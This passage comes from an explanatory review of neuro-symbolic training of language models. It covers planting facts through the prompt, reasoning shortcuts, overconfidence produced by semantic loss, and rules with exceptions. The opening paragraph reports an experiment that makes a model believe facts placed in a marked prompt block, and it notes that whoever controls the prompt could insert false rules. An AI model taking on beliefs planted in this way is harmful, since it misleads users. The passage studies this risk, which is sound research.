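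*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a newer experiment, which fine-tuned one model on documents about many made-up facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked block. The aim is to make the model treat any fact in such a block in its prompt as if it had learned it in pretraining. The method works almost as well as training separately on each fact in some tests, and less well in others, but the rate of belief keeps rising with the number of training facts. If something similar worked for rules, a developer could correct a wrong rule by editing the prompt instead of retraining the model, but anyone else who controlled the prompt could insert a wrong one just as easily.

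### Obeying a correct rule with the wrong concepts

A model can also go wrong when all the rules are correct. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model gives accurate final answers that fit the rules but uses intermediate concepts with unintended meanings.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives an example from driving. The rule is that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data shows the right action for each picture but doesn't say which of the two things is in it. Suppose a model swaps the two concepts:

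| The picture shows | The model detects | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A red light | a pedestrian | stop |
| A pedestrian | a red light | stop |
| Both | both | stop |
| Neither | neither | go |

Every action is right and follows from the rule. More data can't expose the swap, because the table already covers every combination. The error matters only when someone uses the concepts for another purpose. For example, if a developer added a rule that an ambulance may cross on red but must stop for people, this model would not stop for a pedestrian.

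*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. "Red light or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian or red light", so a model can swap the two concepts and still satisfy the rule. Similarly, in the digit-addition task that *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses to define the problem, a model is given pictures of a 3 and a 2 with only their sum, 5, so it could read them as a 4 and a 1. A picture of two 3s labelled 6 would rule out that misreading, but not every task has such examples.

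According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), labels on the final answers are not enough in general to identify the right concepts. In one of its tests, a model must decide whether an odd number of three bits are 1. Training the model to reconstruct its input as well as answer the question did not remove the shortcut, in which the model answers correctly using the wrong concepts.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut, in which models satisfy the constraints trivially, without swapping concepts, and learn nothing about the intended concepts. This happens especially when the constraints provide most of the supervision. The negation-trained LoCo-LM fits this description, since it seems to have ignored what the sentences were about. The negation rule is also symmetric, because swapping "true"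 and "false" throughout leaves it unchanged.

Labelling some of the intermediate concepts directly breaks such symmetries, and LoCo-LM training does this to some extent by fixing the antecedents. Language models may also be less prone to this problem than image classifiers trained from scratch, because words like "flower" and "mortal" already have meanings from pretraining.

### Certainty that the rules don't justify

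The semantic loss that Calanzone and colleagues use treats a model's answers as independent. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption can make a model overconfident.

Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. If the model gives the lamps probabilities $r$ and $g$, the loss is $-\ln(1 - rg)$. A model that can't tell which lamp is on might give each 0.5. If the lamps are treated as independent, this implies a 25% chance that both are on, for a loss of 0.29. Even if the model has learned that exactly one lamp is on, two separate probabilities can't express that. The loss reaches 0 only when the model gives one of the lamps a probability of 0, although the rule gives no reason to choose either.

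Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the same holds for every rule. With independent answers, the loss is lowest only when the model is certain of enough answers to guarantee that the rule holds. For the rule that a flower is mortal, the model must be certain either that a daffodil isn't a flower or that a daffodil is mortal. This is why the daffodil model in the first section still sometimes broke the rule after projection.

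The effect on negation is worse. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to both "daffodils grow in Peru" and its denial. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 1. But the semantic loss treats the two statements as independent, which gives only a 0.5 chance that exactly one is true, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 lower it to 0.54, and only complete certainty brings it to 0. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty even if the developer wants it to express honest uncertainty, and a slight initial preference may decide which statement it favors.

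The assumption does little harm if the fact base settles every answer that a rule constrains. When the antecedent is fixed as true, only "flower: true, mortal: true" satisfies the daffodil rule, so the developer wants certainty. Van Krieken and colleagues also prove that, with independent answers, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, and so easier to minimise) only when the rule simply fixes some of the answers, as it does here. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what their models learn, but they don't measure the effect.

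In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) attribute the bias towards certainty to an incomplete loss. They point out that van Krieken and colleagues use the part of the original semantic loss for examples that satisfy the rule, but omit the part for examples that break it. They tested the full loss by representing each lamp with a picture of a handwritten digit, one for "on" and zero for "off". They trained on 3,200 pairs, including pairs with both lamps on that they labelled as violations, and did not observe the bias.

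This is good evidence that negative examples help. With them, a network can't succeed by treating the red lamp as always off. But each digit clearly shows whether its lamp is on, so the networks have little real uncertainty to represent in this test, and the proof about the shorter loss still holds. LoCo-LMs also use the shorter loss. Adding the other half of the loss would be difficult, because a rule with no exceptions has no violations to use as negative examples.

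### Rules with exceptions and priorities

"Birds fly" has exceptions, and the simplest fix is to write them into the rule: "if X is a bird and not a penguin, X can fly". The revised rule no longer conflicts with "a penguin cannot fly", and the model's original probability of 0.05 now gives a loss of only 0.05. A developer could instead keep the general rule and give the penguin rule a higher priority. How well that works depends on how training combines the two rules.

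| Treatment of the two rules | Where training pushes "a penguin can fly" |
|---|---|
| Separate penalties, equal weights | 0.5 |
| Separate penalties, penguin rule weighted 9 to 1 | 0.1 |
| One formula, both rules absolute | no solution |
| One formula, penguins written in as an exception | 0 |

With separate penalties, the final probability equals the general rule's share of the total weight, so even a heavy weight on the competing rule leaves some of the error. A MaxSAT solver given the same weights would break the lighter rule and answer "no". A ranking of rules that works in a solver therefore needs to be changed before it works as a training penalty. The safest way is to rewrite it as explicit exceptions.

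A list of exceptions is unlikely to be complete. For example, a rule that all birds except penguins fly still trains the model to accept that ostriches fly. If the developer doesn't know all the exceptions, dropping the rule may be better than keeping it, since permissive formulas did far less harm than strict ones in the classifier experiments. Dropping it is better only if the model can learn which other birds fly from labelled facts.

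The rules in BeliefBank are implications and exclusions with no written exceptions, so the LoCo-LM experiments on it don't test this remedy. The nearest evidence for language models is mixed. Liao and colleagues found that stating each rule's priority made some of the judges they studied more consistent and others less consistent.

Another option is to learn each rule's weight from data. Dickens and colleagues provide methods for training the weights of logical rules along with the neural network. If one bird in ten in the training data couldn't fly, the weight of "birds fly" would presumably decrease. But the same weight applies to all birds, so lowering it would make the model less confident that an albatross flies without indicating that a penguin doesn't. A written exception for penguins would make that distinction.

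The score has to account for the exceptions too. A model that correctly answers that a penguin is a bird and can't fly will lose marks for self-consistency if the evaluation uses the original rule that all birds can fly.
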